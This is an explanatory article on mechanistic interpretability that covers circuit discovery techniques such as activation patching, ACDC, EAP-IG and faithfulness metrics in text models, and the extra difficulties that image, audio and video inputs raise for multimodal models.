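# Circuit discovery in multimodal models: why vision and audio pathways are harder to map than text

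## What a circuit is and how it is found in a text model

A circuit is a small set of parts and connections in a neural network that is enough to carry out a particular task. Circuit discovery is a set of techniques for finding circuits. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. To find a circuit, researchers switch off parts of the network, or overwrite them with values from another input, and measure how the answer changes.

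Mechanistic interpretability started with vision models, but most tools for finding circuits were developed later, on language models that read and write only text. Multimodal models also accept images or sound. Many contain an ordinary language model and extra networks that turn a picture or recording into vectors the language model can process. The text tools are hard to apply to multimodal models because they rely on properties of written text that pictures and recordings mostly lack. This reliance is easiest to see in text-only models, where the tools first worked.

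### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which read the residual stream and add their output to it. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one and brings back a transformed version of what those positions hold. An MLP block processes each position separately, passing its vector through a large bank of neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit,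 for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Much of the early work on circuits used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

Since the residual stream is a running sum, the input to any part is the sum of everything that earlier parts have written. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use this fact in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* to represent the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. Each edge is one term in a sum, so a researcher can change what head A contributes to head B without changing what A contributes to any other part. The number of edges grows quickly with model size. GPT-2 small has 32,491, while Llama-3.2-1B, still small by present standards, has 386,713 by Wu and Barez's count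 in *Query Circuits* (2026).

Formally, if the model is a graph $G = (V, E)$ with nodes $V$ and edges $E$, a circuit is a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. The researcher chooses what counts as a node. It can be a whole MLP block, a single neuron, an attention head across the entire text, or a head at one token position. Some recent work instead uses features learned by transcoders as nodes and connects them in attribution graphs. Finer nodes allow a more exact explanation but make the search larger.

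### One task from start to finish

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A short algorithm solves the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated similar prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, each one token long.

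They measured how well the model does by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because much of the rest went to continuations that are neither name. The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names.

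The next step is to write a comparison prompt, called the counterfactual. The simplest one changes a single word, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is now "John". Any value inside the model that is the same on both prompts cannot account for the different answers. Studies differ in what they swap. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was the right answer. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the task, because when a random name is swapped in, researchers find the circuit for choosing the right name over a random one, which is not quite the same as producing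 the right name.

In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores every component's output. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one head's output with its stored value, which all later layers then use in their computations. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 to, say, 1, that head carried information the answer depends on. If the difference hardly changes, the head did not matter, at least while everything else was working normally.

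Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which swaps a head's value only along chosen routes to later parts of the model. This separates the head's direct influence from what passes through other heads. Working backwards from the output, they found three heads in the late layers that write the correct name into the final position, and called them name movers. Four somewhat earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Earlier still, another group detects that a name has occurred twice. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups and covered 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

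To test the circuit, they knocked out every attention head outside it and measured the logit difference again. It came to about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Their test prompts came from the same generator as their discovery prompts. Later work separates discovery and test prompts more strictly, because a circuit chosen on one batch of prompts may fit quirks specific to that batch. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that supplies 10,000 prompts for discovery, 10,000 for tuning and two test sets of 1,000 each for the indirect-object task. One of the test sets is hidden from participants and contains names and objects that appear in none of the public data.

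The circuit is only part of the mechanism, despite the 87% figure. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Even so, a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model with logit differences up to 3.09 apart. The MLP blocks also stayed on throughout. Removing all of them after the first layer destroys the model's performance on the task, so the 26 heads explain how names move between positions but leave an unknown amount of other work unexplained.

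### What to put in place of a removed component

Removing a component's term from the sum requires choosing a value to replace it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give the usual options in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. If $f(x)$ is a component's output on input $x$, zero ablation sets $f(x) \leftarrow 0$. Mean ablation sets $f(x) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$, the component's average output over a dataset $D$. Counterfactual ablation sets $f(x) \leftarrow f(\tilde{x})$, its output on a comparison input $\tilde{x}$. This is the same replacement as in activation patching, but applied to every component one wants to remove.

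Zero ablation sets a head's output to 0, which is an arbitrary value. If a head always outputs something near 5, later parts of the model will have adjusted to that during training, and setting it to 0 disturbs them even where the head carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced outputs with their mean instead. An average keeps whatever is constant across the dataset and erases whatever varies, so the dataset has to be chosen carefully. The indirect-object prompts always repeat one name, and an average over these prompts would preserve the repetition that the circuit uses. They therefore averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names.

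Counterfactual ablation partly avoids both problems because it inserts values the model produces on an ordinary input. It removes only the difference between the two prompts. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it because more interpretability projects had used it. But they found that it isn't always the better choice, since on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, their method did poorly with counterfactual values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

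### Measuring faithfulness

Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's logit difference directly with the model's. Most later studies first subtract a floor, the score that remains when every component is ablated. The resulting quantity is faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answer and the counterfactual one, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. With all components set to their counterfactual values the model leans toward the counterfactual answer, and the difference is −1. The circuit alone reaches 3. Its faithfulness is then

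$$\frac{3 - (-1)}{4 - (-1)} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

Without the floor, the same circuit would score 3/4, or 0.75. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a model with all its components removed.

Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some components work against the correct answer (GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the name they attend to), and a circuit that omits them can score above 1. The ratio also becomes erratic when the denominator is small. Wu and Barez give an exam question on which Llama-3.2-1B scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the counterfactual, while a circuit scored 0.10. The circuit's faithfulness was 2.15, which has no sensible interpretation. The ratio usually stays between 0 and 1 on the curated tasks used in the circuit literature, but *Transformer Circuit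 Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small changes in how it is measured often shift the score considerably.

A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, because a large enough subgraph will always do well. Researchers often set a target and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) accept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8 on prompts they did not use for discovery. Mueller and colleagues instead compute faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them, and take the average distance from 1, so that 0 is a perfect result. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, a random ranking of edges scores 0.75. A simple gradient method scores 0.29 when it looks for edges with mean ablation and 0.03 with counterfactual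 ablation. But all the circuits were tested with counterfactual ablation, and Mueller and colleagues say that a search under the same conditions as the test should be expected to do better.

### Searching through the edges

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the complete graph and visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value each edge carries with its counterfactual value, and uses KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes the edge; otherwise it restores it. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

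On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified. But the results depend heavily on the choice of counterfactual prompts, and in one case even on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. The larger obstacle is the amount of computation, because ACDC must run the model separately for each edge.

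Gradients offer a way around that. A gradient gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as an internal value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all internal values at once. Multiplying a component's gradient by the difference between its original and counterfactual values estimates the effect of patching it. This method is called attribution patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

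EAP's estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with those from actual patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The two matched weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. It still recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which suggests that finding a circuit doesn't require an accurate effect for every edge, and that roughly separating important edges from unimportant ones may be enough.

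The trouble with a slope is that it holds at one point only. If the logit difference is flat around the original prompt but drops sharply halfway to the counterfactual, the slope at the original is zero and an important edge gets a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique called integrated gradients, which takes the slope at several points between the two prompts and averages. Their version for edges is EAP-IG. The same idea serves for single components, where its usual name is AP-IG, and Nikankin and colleagues write the score as

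$$E(u, p, p') = \left| \left(a_{u,p'} - a_{u,p}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}\!\left(r, r' \mid \mathrm{do}\!\left(e = e' + \tfrac{i}{k}(e - e')\right)\right)}{\partial a_{u,p}} \right|$$

The component under examination is $u$, for example one attention head at one position. The original prompt $p$ has answer $r$, and the counterfactual prompt $p'$ has answer $r'$. The outputs of $u$ on these prompts are $a_{u,p}$ and $a_{u,p'}$, so the first bracket is the change that patching would make. $\mathrm{LD}(r, r')$ is the logit of $r$ minus the logit of $r'$. The input embeddings of $p$ and $p'$ are $e$ and $e'$, and the expression after "do" sets the model's input to a blend of the two. The number of blends is $k$, usually 5. With $k = 5$, the input at $i = 1$ is a fifth of the way from the counterfactual to the original, and at $i = 5$ it is the original.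 The fraction with the $\partial$ signs is the slope of the logit difference with respect to the output of $u$, and the sum divided by $k$ is the average slope. The outer bars take the absolute value, so a component that works against the right answer also counts as important.

For example, suppose a component outputs a single value, 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the counterfactual, and the average slope over the five blends is −0.4. Patching it should change the logit difference by about (5 − 2) × (−0.4) = −1.2, so its score is 1.2. The researcher averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the top few per cent of components. With $k = 1$, the formula becomes plain attribution patching. EAP-IG scores each edge using the output of the sending node and the slope at the input of the receiving node, but is otherwise the same.

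Averaging often makes a large difference. Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on choosing between singular and plural verbs, and found that plain EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they were allowed 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, without which little else works, while EAP-IG found it. But on the indirect-object task, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. Mueller and colleagues tried a wider set of models and tasks and found that EAP-IG did best on average. It has become a common default.

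Real patching, which the gradient methods approximate, is not reliably better than they are. In the benchmark, it came first for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task but did badly on a newer model, Qwen-2.5, where its average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples because it takes so long to run, which may explain part of this result. The rest may arise because real patching, like the gradient methods, scores each edge as if the others stayed in place, while the final test removes thousands of edges together. The backup heads show how misleading such scores can be.

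Later work has mostly refined the scoring and the selection. Arad and colleagues describe 2025 competition entries that averaged the scores of several methods or discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the best entry reduced the distance from 0.03 to 0.02, which leaves little room for improvement on that task, at least by that measure.

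### What the method takes from text

This task suits these techniques unusually well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it again because a single token determines whether the model was right and the templates vary along controlled dimensions such as names and places. Both properties depend on the input and output being discrete tokens. The logit difference compares two specific vocabulary entries, and Mueller and colleagues checked that every name was one token in every model they used. Even text is harder to work with when an answer spans several tokens, and they left two model families out of their arithmetic tests because those models split numbers into separate digits.

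Discrete tokens also allow clean swaps. Changing "John" to "Mary" alters only one word and keeps the prompt the same length. Patching depends on the equal length, since it puts the value from the tenth position of one run into the tenth position of the other. The formula for AP-IG also depends on it, because $e - e'$ subtracts one list of embeddings from another, entry by entry.

A given position, such as position ten, must also have the same role in both prompts. In the indirect-object templates, researchers know which position holds the second mention of the subject, so they can treat a head at that position as a separate node. Wang and colleagues computed their averages separately for each template to avoid mixing verbs with names. Nikankin and colleagues align all prompts for a task and discard those that do not fit, a constraint they describe as standard in circuit discovery.

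Text also has the advantage that people can read its tokens. When a head attends from the end of the sentence to the word "Mary", the analyst sees a name and can guess what the head does. Wang and colleagues tested their guess about the name movers by passing the model's internal vector for a name through the head's own weights and converting the result into vocabulary scores. For each of the three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The label "name mover" is based on this check, which works because both the input and the output are words.

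## How images and sound enter a model and enlarge the search

Most multimodal models process an image or recording in three steps. An encoder, which is a separate neural network, converts it into a list of vectors. An adapter, often a single matrix, fits these vectors to the width of the language model. The language model, here called the decoder, then processes them alongside the question and writes the answer. Inside the decoder, an image is a run of extra positions in the prompt. Activation patching works at these positions as it does at text positions, but there are far more of them, and it is harder to tell what each one represents.

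### From a picture to 256 tokens

Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, is a typical case. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model first resizes each picture to 896 × 896 pixels. The encoder, a vision transformer of about 400 million parameters, then cuts the picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, making a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. Each patch becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers in which every patch can attend to every other.

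All 4,096 vectors would take up as much of the decoder's context as several pages of text, so the model averages each 4 × 4 block of neighbouring vectors into one, leaving a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the last step, a linear projection to the width of the decoder, which produces the 256 image tokens. Unlike text tokens, image tokens have no entries in the vocabulary, and two different pictures will almost never produce the same token.

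In the decoder, text positions attend only to themselves and earlier positions, because the model is predicting what comes next. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, notes that Gemma 3 makes an exception for images, where every token can attend to every other token of the same picture. When tracing text, researchers can rule out any influence of later words on earlier ones. They can't do this for tokens within a picture, because information can pass between any two of them in one layer. A value patched at one corner may therefore affect the opposite corner a layer later.

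The image tokens still cannot use text that comes after the picture. If the question follows the image, the values at the image positions are the same for any question, so a researcher can compute them once and reuse them. *PaliGemma* (2024), however, describes an earlier Google model in which image tokens also attend to the prompt, so that they can adjust to the task. In that model, changing the question's wording can alter every value at the image positions.

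Squeezing a wide or detailed picture into a fixed square can make small text unreadable, so Gemma 3 can also cut the picture into crops and encode each one separately. Each crop takes 256 tokens, so the total varies with the number of crops. On questions about infographics, cropping raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 59.4 to 76.4. Users can switch cropping off, and then every picture has the same number of tokens. This makes patching's equal-length requirement easier to meet with images than with text.

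### From a recording to tokens

Sound can enter a language model in two ways, which Modica and Landin (2025) call continuous and discrete in *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*. In the continuous design, which resembles Gemma 3's treatment of images, a speech encoder turns the recording into vectors, a further step reduces their number, and a projection fits them to the decoder. Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, the two models examined by Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, use this design. Cho and colleagues had to adapt TransformerLens, a standard software library for circuit work on text models, to accept such inputs.

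The discrete design represents sound as tokens from a fixed set. Spirit LM, the model in Modica and Landin's thesis, uses a speech encoder called HuBERT to turn a recording into vectors, then replaces each vector with the number of the nearest cluster centre. These numbers are the speech tokens. Spirit LM's developers added them to the vocabulary of a text model, Llama 2, and continued training it on mixed sequences of speech and text, with a marker at each switch between the two. The decoder looks up a speech token's vector in a table, as it does for a word.

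Modica and Landin chose a discrete model because existing interpretability techniques suit it better. But each speech token covers roughly a single speech sound, or part of one, so a spoken sentence needs many more tokens than a written one, and nothing marks where a word begins. To find the tokens for a particular word, they used forced alignment. A speech recogniser estimates which letter is being spoken at each moment, and an algorithm finds the best match between the known transcript and the recording, which gives each word a start and end time. If a word runs from 0.80 to 1.25 seconds and the model uses, say, 25 tokens per second, the word falls between positions 20 and 32.

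Rounding each vector to the nearest cluster is convenient but discards detail. Modica and Landin note that continuous inputs preserve a finer representation of the audio, while discrete ones have trouble retaining nuances of meaning. We may therefore learn little from a circuit in Spirit LM about how a continuous model uses tone of voice or background noise. Individual tokens are unreadable in both designs, so researchers need a transcript and an alignment to know that positions 20 to 32 contain "Rome".

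### Designs that put the boundary elsewhere

Some models keep the image out of the decoder's sequence. In T5Gemma 2, which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* compares with Gemma 3, image tokens and the input text first go through a transformer encoder with two-way attention. Each decoder layer then attends to its own earlier positions and, through cross-attention, to the encoder's final output. The decoder has no image positions to patch, so a researcher has to follow the edges from the encoder's final output to every decoder layer. Much of the computation that combines image and text may already have happened in the encoder.

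Other models have no separate encoder and learn to handle all their inputs together from the beginning. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model of this kind. The model cuts a picture into patches of 48 × 48 pixels, multiplies each by one large matrix, and adds the patch's coordinates. The matrix takes the place of the 550-million-parameter encoder used in the larger Gemma 4 models. The model also splits sound into 40-millisecond chunks, each a list of 640 raw measurements, and projects these directly. This produces 25 audio tokens per second, so a ten-second recording takes up about as many positions as a picture in Gemma 3.

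Without an encoder, a map of the decoder would cover nearly everything between the pixels and the answer. But the decoder would have to do the early visual work itself, which may make its circuits larger, and it may do that work less well. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares models by how much an image helps them predict the accompanying text. With about 260 image tokens each, a Gemma 4 model with an encoder gained 0.20 nats more from the image than the 12-billion-parameter model without one (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The two models also differ in size and architecture, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

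### Counting the nodes

How much an image enlarges the graph depends on the size of the decoder, and the published figures for Gemma-3-4B conflict. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 layers and 34 attention heads, while the *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* entry in the Gemma documentation lists 34 layers with eight heads each. The figure of 34 heads is probably the layer count repeated by mistake. At eight heads per layer, the decoder has 272 heads. Both sources give 10,240 MLP neurons per layer, for a total of 348,160.

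If a neuron counts as one node wherever it is active, these totals are the same for a word and a picture. The graph grows when researchers treat a neuron at each position as a separate node, as they must if they want to know where in the input the evidence lies. For one image the count is

$$34 \times 10{,}240 \times 256 = 89{,}128{,}960,$$

or about 89 million. A text prompt of ten tokens gives about 3.5 million. The same calculation works for attention heads, for the vision encoder, which has 27 layers with 16 heads and 4,304 neurons each, and for a short video.

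| Input | Network | Positions | Heads × positions | MLP neurons × positions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten text tokens | Decoder | 10 | 2,720 | 3.5 million |
| One image | Decoder | 256 | 69,632 | 89 million |
| One image | Encoder | 4,096 | 1.8 million | 476 million |
| One minute of video, one frame per second | Decoder | 15,360 | 4.2 million | 5.3 billion |

The number of possible links between positions grows even faster. With ten text tokens, a head has 55 possible links, counting each position's link to itself. With 256 image tokens and two-way attention, it has 65,536. That is nearly 1,200 times as many links for about 26 times as many positions.

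These numbers make it impractical to patch one node at a time. At a hundred runs per second, patching every neuron at every image position would take about ten days for a single pair of pictures. Gradient methods such as AP-IG don't need a separate run for each node, but a score for every node doesn't settle which nodes matter. If chance alone lifted one irrelevant neuron in 100,000 above the cut-off, ten text tokens would yield about 35 false finds and an image about 890. The researcher therefore needs more examples to average out the noise. Even a circuit with 1% of the image nodes has about 890,000 parts, far too many to examine one by one.

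Grouping positions is one way to keep the graph manageable. Cho and colleagues divide the prompt into data positions, which hold the recording or text, query positions, which hold the question, and the generation position, where the model produces the answer. They can then check whether the circuits for text and sound use the same components in each part. But this treats the data positions as one block, so the comparison no longer shows which moment of the recording mattered.

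### What a map of the decoder leaves out

Most circuit studies of multimodal models start at the decoder and take the encoder's output as given. Yang and colleagues, for example, train a transcoder for each of the decoder's 34 MLP blocks but none for the encoder. They use the encoder's attention patterns only to help identify what an image token depicts. Starting at the decoder makes sense because it combines the image with the question and is similar enough to a text model for existing tools to work. Including the encoder would also add 476 million position-specific neurons, more than five times as many as the image occupies in the decoder.

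The encoder nonetheless has a large effect on performance. Google DeepMind trained small versions of Gemma with encoders that took pictures at 256, 448 or 896 pixels across. All three encoders passed 256 tokens to the decoder, but scores on questions about scanned documents rose with resolution, from 31.9 to 45.4 to 59.8. A graph of the decoder would have the same nodes in all three cases, even though the score almost doubled between the lowest resolution and the highest.

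Studying the decoder circuit alone can therefore mislead researchers about where a failure occurs. If the encoder has blurred a small sign so badly that "open" and "closed" look alike, the decoder may process the sign normally and still give the wrong answer. Conversely, if the encoder has already recognised an animal as an otter, the decoder only has to turn that information into a word, so its circuit will look simple.

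Faithfulness scores cannot reveal this, because the encoder runs in full both when researchers test the circuit and when they test the whole model. Even a score near 1 measures only how well the circuit works on image tokens the encoder has already produced. Tests of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small had a similar limitation because they left the MLP blocks switched on, but here the part left on is an entire network, the encoder.

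The boundary also makes it harder to tell where the evidence came from. An image token in Gemma 3 nominally covers 56 × 56 pixels, but the patches exchange information through 27 layers of attention before the model averages them into tokens. A token over empty sky may therefore carry information about a bird elsewhere in the picture. If patching that token changes the answer, the decoder used information stored in the token, but that information didn't necessarily come from that area of sky.

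Researchers can still study the encoder. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports on sparse autoencoders trained inside the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a layer's activity into a small number of separately interpretable features, which researchers can then trace within the encoder. To connect these features to a decoder circuit, they would still have to follow the features' effects through the remaining encoder layers, the averaging and the projection.

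### A place in a picture has no fixed role

In the indirect-object templates, the second mention of the subject was always at the same position. Image tokens also have fixed positions, but those positions don't determine their roles. Token 137 in Gemma 3 is always in the ninth row and ninth column of the grid, but it may fall on a dog in one picture and on grass in the next.

This makes the usual practice of averaging scores over many examples less effective. Suppose a neuron matters only at the tokens that show the dog, and the dog fills 16 of the 256 positions but appears in a different place each time. At any one position, the neuron's average score will be about a sixteenth of its score where the dog is. A neuron that responds weakly to something in the same corner of every picture could rank higher. Averaging over the whole image avoids this bias but doesn't show where the neuron mattered.

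Speech has the same problem in time, because a faster speaker reaches the same word at an earlier token. When Cho and colleagues compared the internal values for written and spoken versions, they compared each token with all those in the other version and kept the closest match, instead of pairing tokens by position. This works for measuring similarity, but patching requires a definite pair of positions, and the closest match may not have the same role.

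In newer models, the grid itself can vary. Gemma 4 models with vision encoders preserve a picture's proportions and let users set the maximum number of tokens to 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. The same position in the token sequence may then fall near the middle of one picture and near the bottom of another. At the highest setting, a single picture would give a decoder the size of Gemma-3-4B's about 390 million position-specific neurons.

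### Video and combined input

Video multiplies the count again. Ji estimates that the 128,000-token context of the larger Gemma 3 models holds about 500 images, or a little over eight minutes of video at one frame per second. One minute takes 15,360 tokens, many of which may show nearly the same thing. This redundancy complicates ablation. If an object stays in view for twenty seconds, removing it from one frame may change nothing, because the model can still use the other frames.

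The architecture does rule out some direct links. In 29 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, attention reaches back only 1,024 tokens, or four video frames. Only the other five layers can carry information directly from the start of a one-minute clip to the answer. Those five are a natural place to start a search, but information can also reach the answer in shorter steps through the positions in between.

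Sound adds comparatively few tokens. At Gemma 4's rate of 25 per second, a minute of audio takes 1,500 positions, while sixty frames take 4,200 at the lowest image setting and 67,200 at the highest. The greater difficulty is working out which input the answer came from. A question about a video of someone speaking might be answerable from the lip movements, the voice, a caption or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities, compared with three for a model with two inputs. Cho and colleagues also cite earlier findings that text or images often suppress audio in models that take all three. A circuit found with the sound alone may therefore behave differently once the picture is present.

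## Building the comparison image or recording

The effect measured by activation patching can come from any difference between the two inputs. In the indirect-object prompts, only the names differed. Photographs of a puppy and a goat may also differ in lighting, camera angle, background and how much of the frame the animal fills, and patching copies those differences too. The AP-IG score has the same weakness because it counts the whole change in a component's output, whatever caused it.

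The logit difference filters out some irrelevant differences between inputs. If a darker background lowers the logits of "puppy" and "goat" equally, the difference between them stays the same, and a component that carries only brightness is assigned no effect. But if the puppies in a dataset mostly lie on carpets and the goats mostly stand on rocks, a component that responds to carpet will push the answer towards "puppy" and look like part of the circuit for recognising animals. A good comparison input therefore changes little besides the fact in question and has a definite, different answer.

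A single token can represent "puppy" in text, but no single pixel can do so in an image, where the animal covers many patches and its shadow falls on others. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Through Circuits* that researchers therefore can't confine a change in an image to one unit of the model's representation. In a recording, replacing a word with a longer or shorter one also shifts the timing of everything that follows.

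### Noise on the image

The simplest approach is to damage the original picture rather than use a second one. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) tests this on BLIP, a 2022 vision-language model that keeps image vectors separate from its text sequence. An image encoder turns the picture into 577 vectors. A question encoder accesses these through cross-attention while it processes the question, and an answer decoder then generates a one-word answer.

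Palit and colleagues ran BLIP on a normal picture, such as a brown cow with the question "What is the color of the animal?", and stored the internal values. They then disturbed all 577 image vectors with random noise, so that the answer came out wrong. In the noisy run, they restored the stored value at one layer $L$ and one token $T$ and measured how far the right answer recovered. This is patching in the opposite direction from the indirect-object example, since a clean value goes into a corrupted run. Their score is

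$$\Gamma_{L,T} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. If "brown" has a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture, 0.1 on the noisy one and 0.3 after the patch, the score is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

Palit and colleagues used questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly, compared with 26% for locations and 3% for counting. Averaged over 200 examples, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers had much effect, and it had that effect at every token. In the answer decoder, the last three layers mattered most. The team suggests that BLIP may process the picture and the question separately until the end, or that the last layers may override earlier ones that contribute a little.

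A third possibility is that the noise itself could make early layers look unimportant, even if they do essential work on an undamaged image. After the patch, the later layers of the question encoder still take input from the damaged image. A value restored in layer 5 soon mixes with the noise that layers 6 to 11 bring in, while a value restored in the last layer does not.

Researchers also have to judge how strong the noise should be. Palit and colleagues tried factors from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because weak noise leaves almost nothing to restore and very strong noise makes restoration impossible. They say they don't know why some parts of the model are more sensitive to noise than others, or why more noise doesn't always do more damage. It's also unclear how they applied the noise, because the paper describes it both as added to the vectors, which can overwhelm the original values, and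 as a factor that multiplies them, which rescales those values.

Noise also removes the cow, the field and the colour together, so a restored value can score well by carrying information about any of them. And because noise doesn't turn the brown cow into a black one, there is no rival answer to compare with "brown", so a component that merely makes colour words more likely will get credit too.

### Matched pairs of photographs

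In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced the noise with a second real photograph whose label differs from the first one's in one respect, and called the two a semantic image pair. One of their datasets, SVO-Probes, labels pictures by subject, verb and object, so they could match "puppy, lying, grass" with "goat, lying, grass". Another, MIT-States, shows objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings. A third contains small black-and-white photographs of faces with different expressions. For every picture, they wrote a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and they put the right option first in half of the questions.

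These comparison images are ordinary pictures, and each has a definite answer that differs from the original's. But the pairs are matched only by label. The puppy and the goat lie on different lawns, in different light, and the happy and angry faces may belong to different people. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider this acceptable because earlier work found that vision transformers recognise objects against many backgrounds. That finding concerns the models' output, though, while patching copies internal values, which can differ from lawn to lawn even when the model recognises the goat on each one.

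Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the two kinds of corruption, noise and matched pairs, on BLIP and on LLaVA-1.5, which places image tokens in the decoder's sequence. Only the last MLP layers stood out when they used noise, whereas the middle layers stood out when they used matched pairs. Swapping words in the question gave a pattern similar to the one from matched pairs, with somewhat more weight on early layers. They note that earlier studies of language models also found the middle layers important, and they conclude that matched pairs are the more reliable method.

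The difference between the noise and matched-pair results is strong evidence that the choice of corruption can change the result. It is weaker evidence that the matched pairs identify the right layers, because nobody knew in advance which layers BLIP uses. Testing on a model built to run a known algorithm, like the tiny transformers Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC, would give stronger evidence. The sample is also selective, because the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly. BLIP answered 16% of the SVO-Probes questions correctly under their strict scoring, which required the exact word form.

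They went on to patch attention heads one at a time and looked for heads with unusually large effects on all three tasks. In BLIP they found three such heads, all in cross-attention:

- A head in layer 3 links a word to the part of the picture it describes. It connects "puppy" with the puppy and a word for an emotion with the mouth.
- A head in layer 5 usually attends away from the object that the word names.
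- A head in layer 0 reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise attract a great deal of it.

In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both images and text only reduced attention to uninformative image patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues infer that cross-attention links words to regions of an image, while self-attention, at least in LLaVA, does not. They based this on patching two positions in LLaVA's prompt. At the word for the correct answer, the largest average effect was 0.016, so they turned to the marker after which the model writes its reply, where some heads reached 0.4. This method would have missed a head that links words to regions at any other position.

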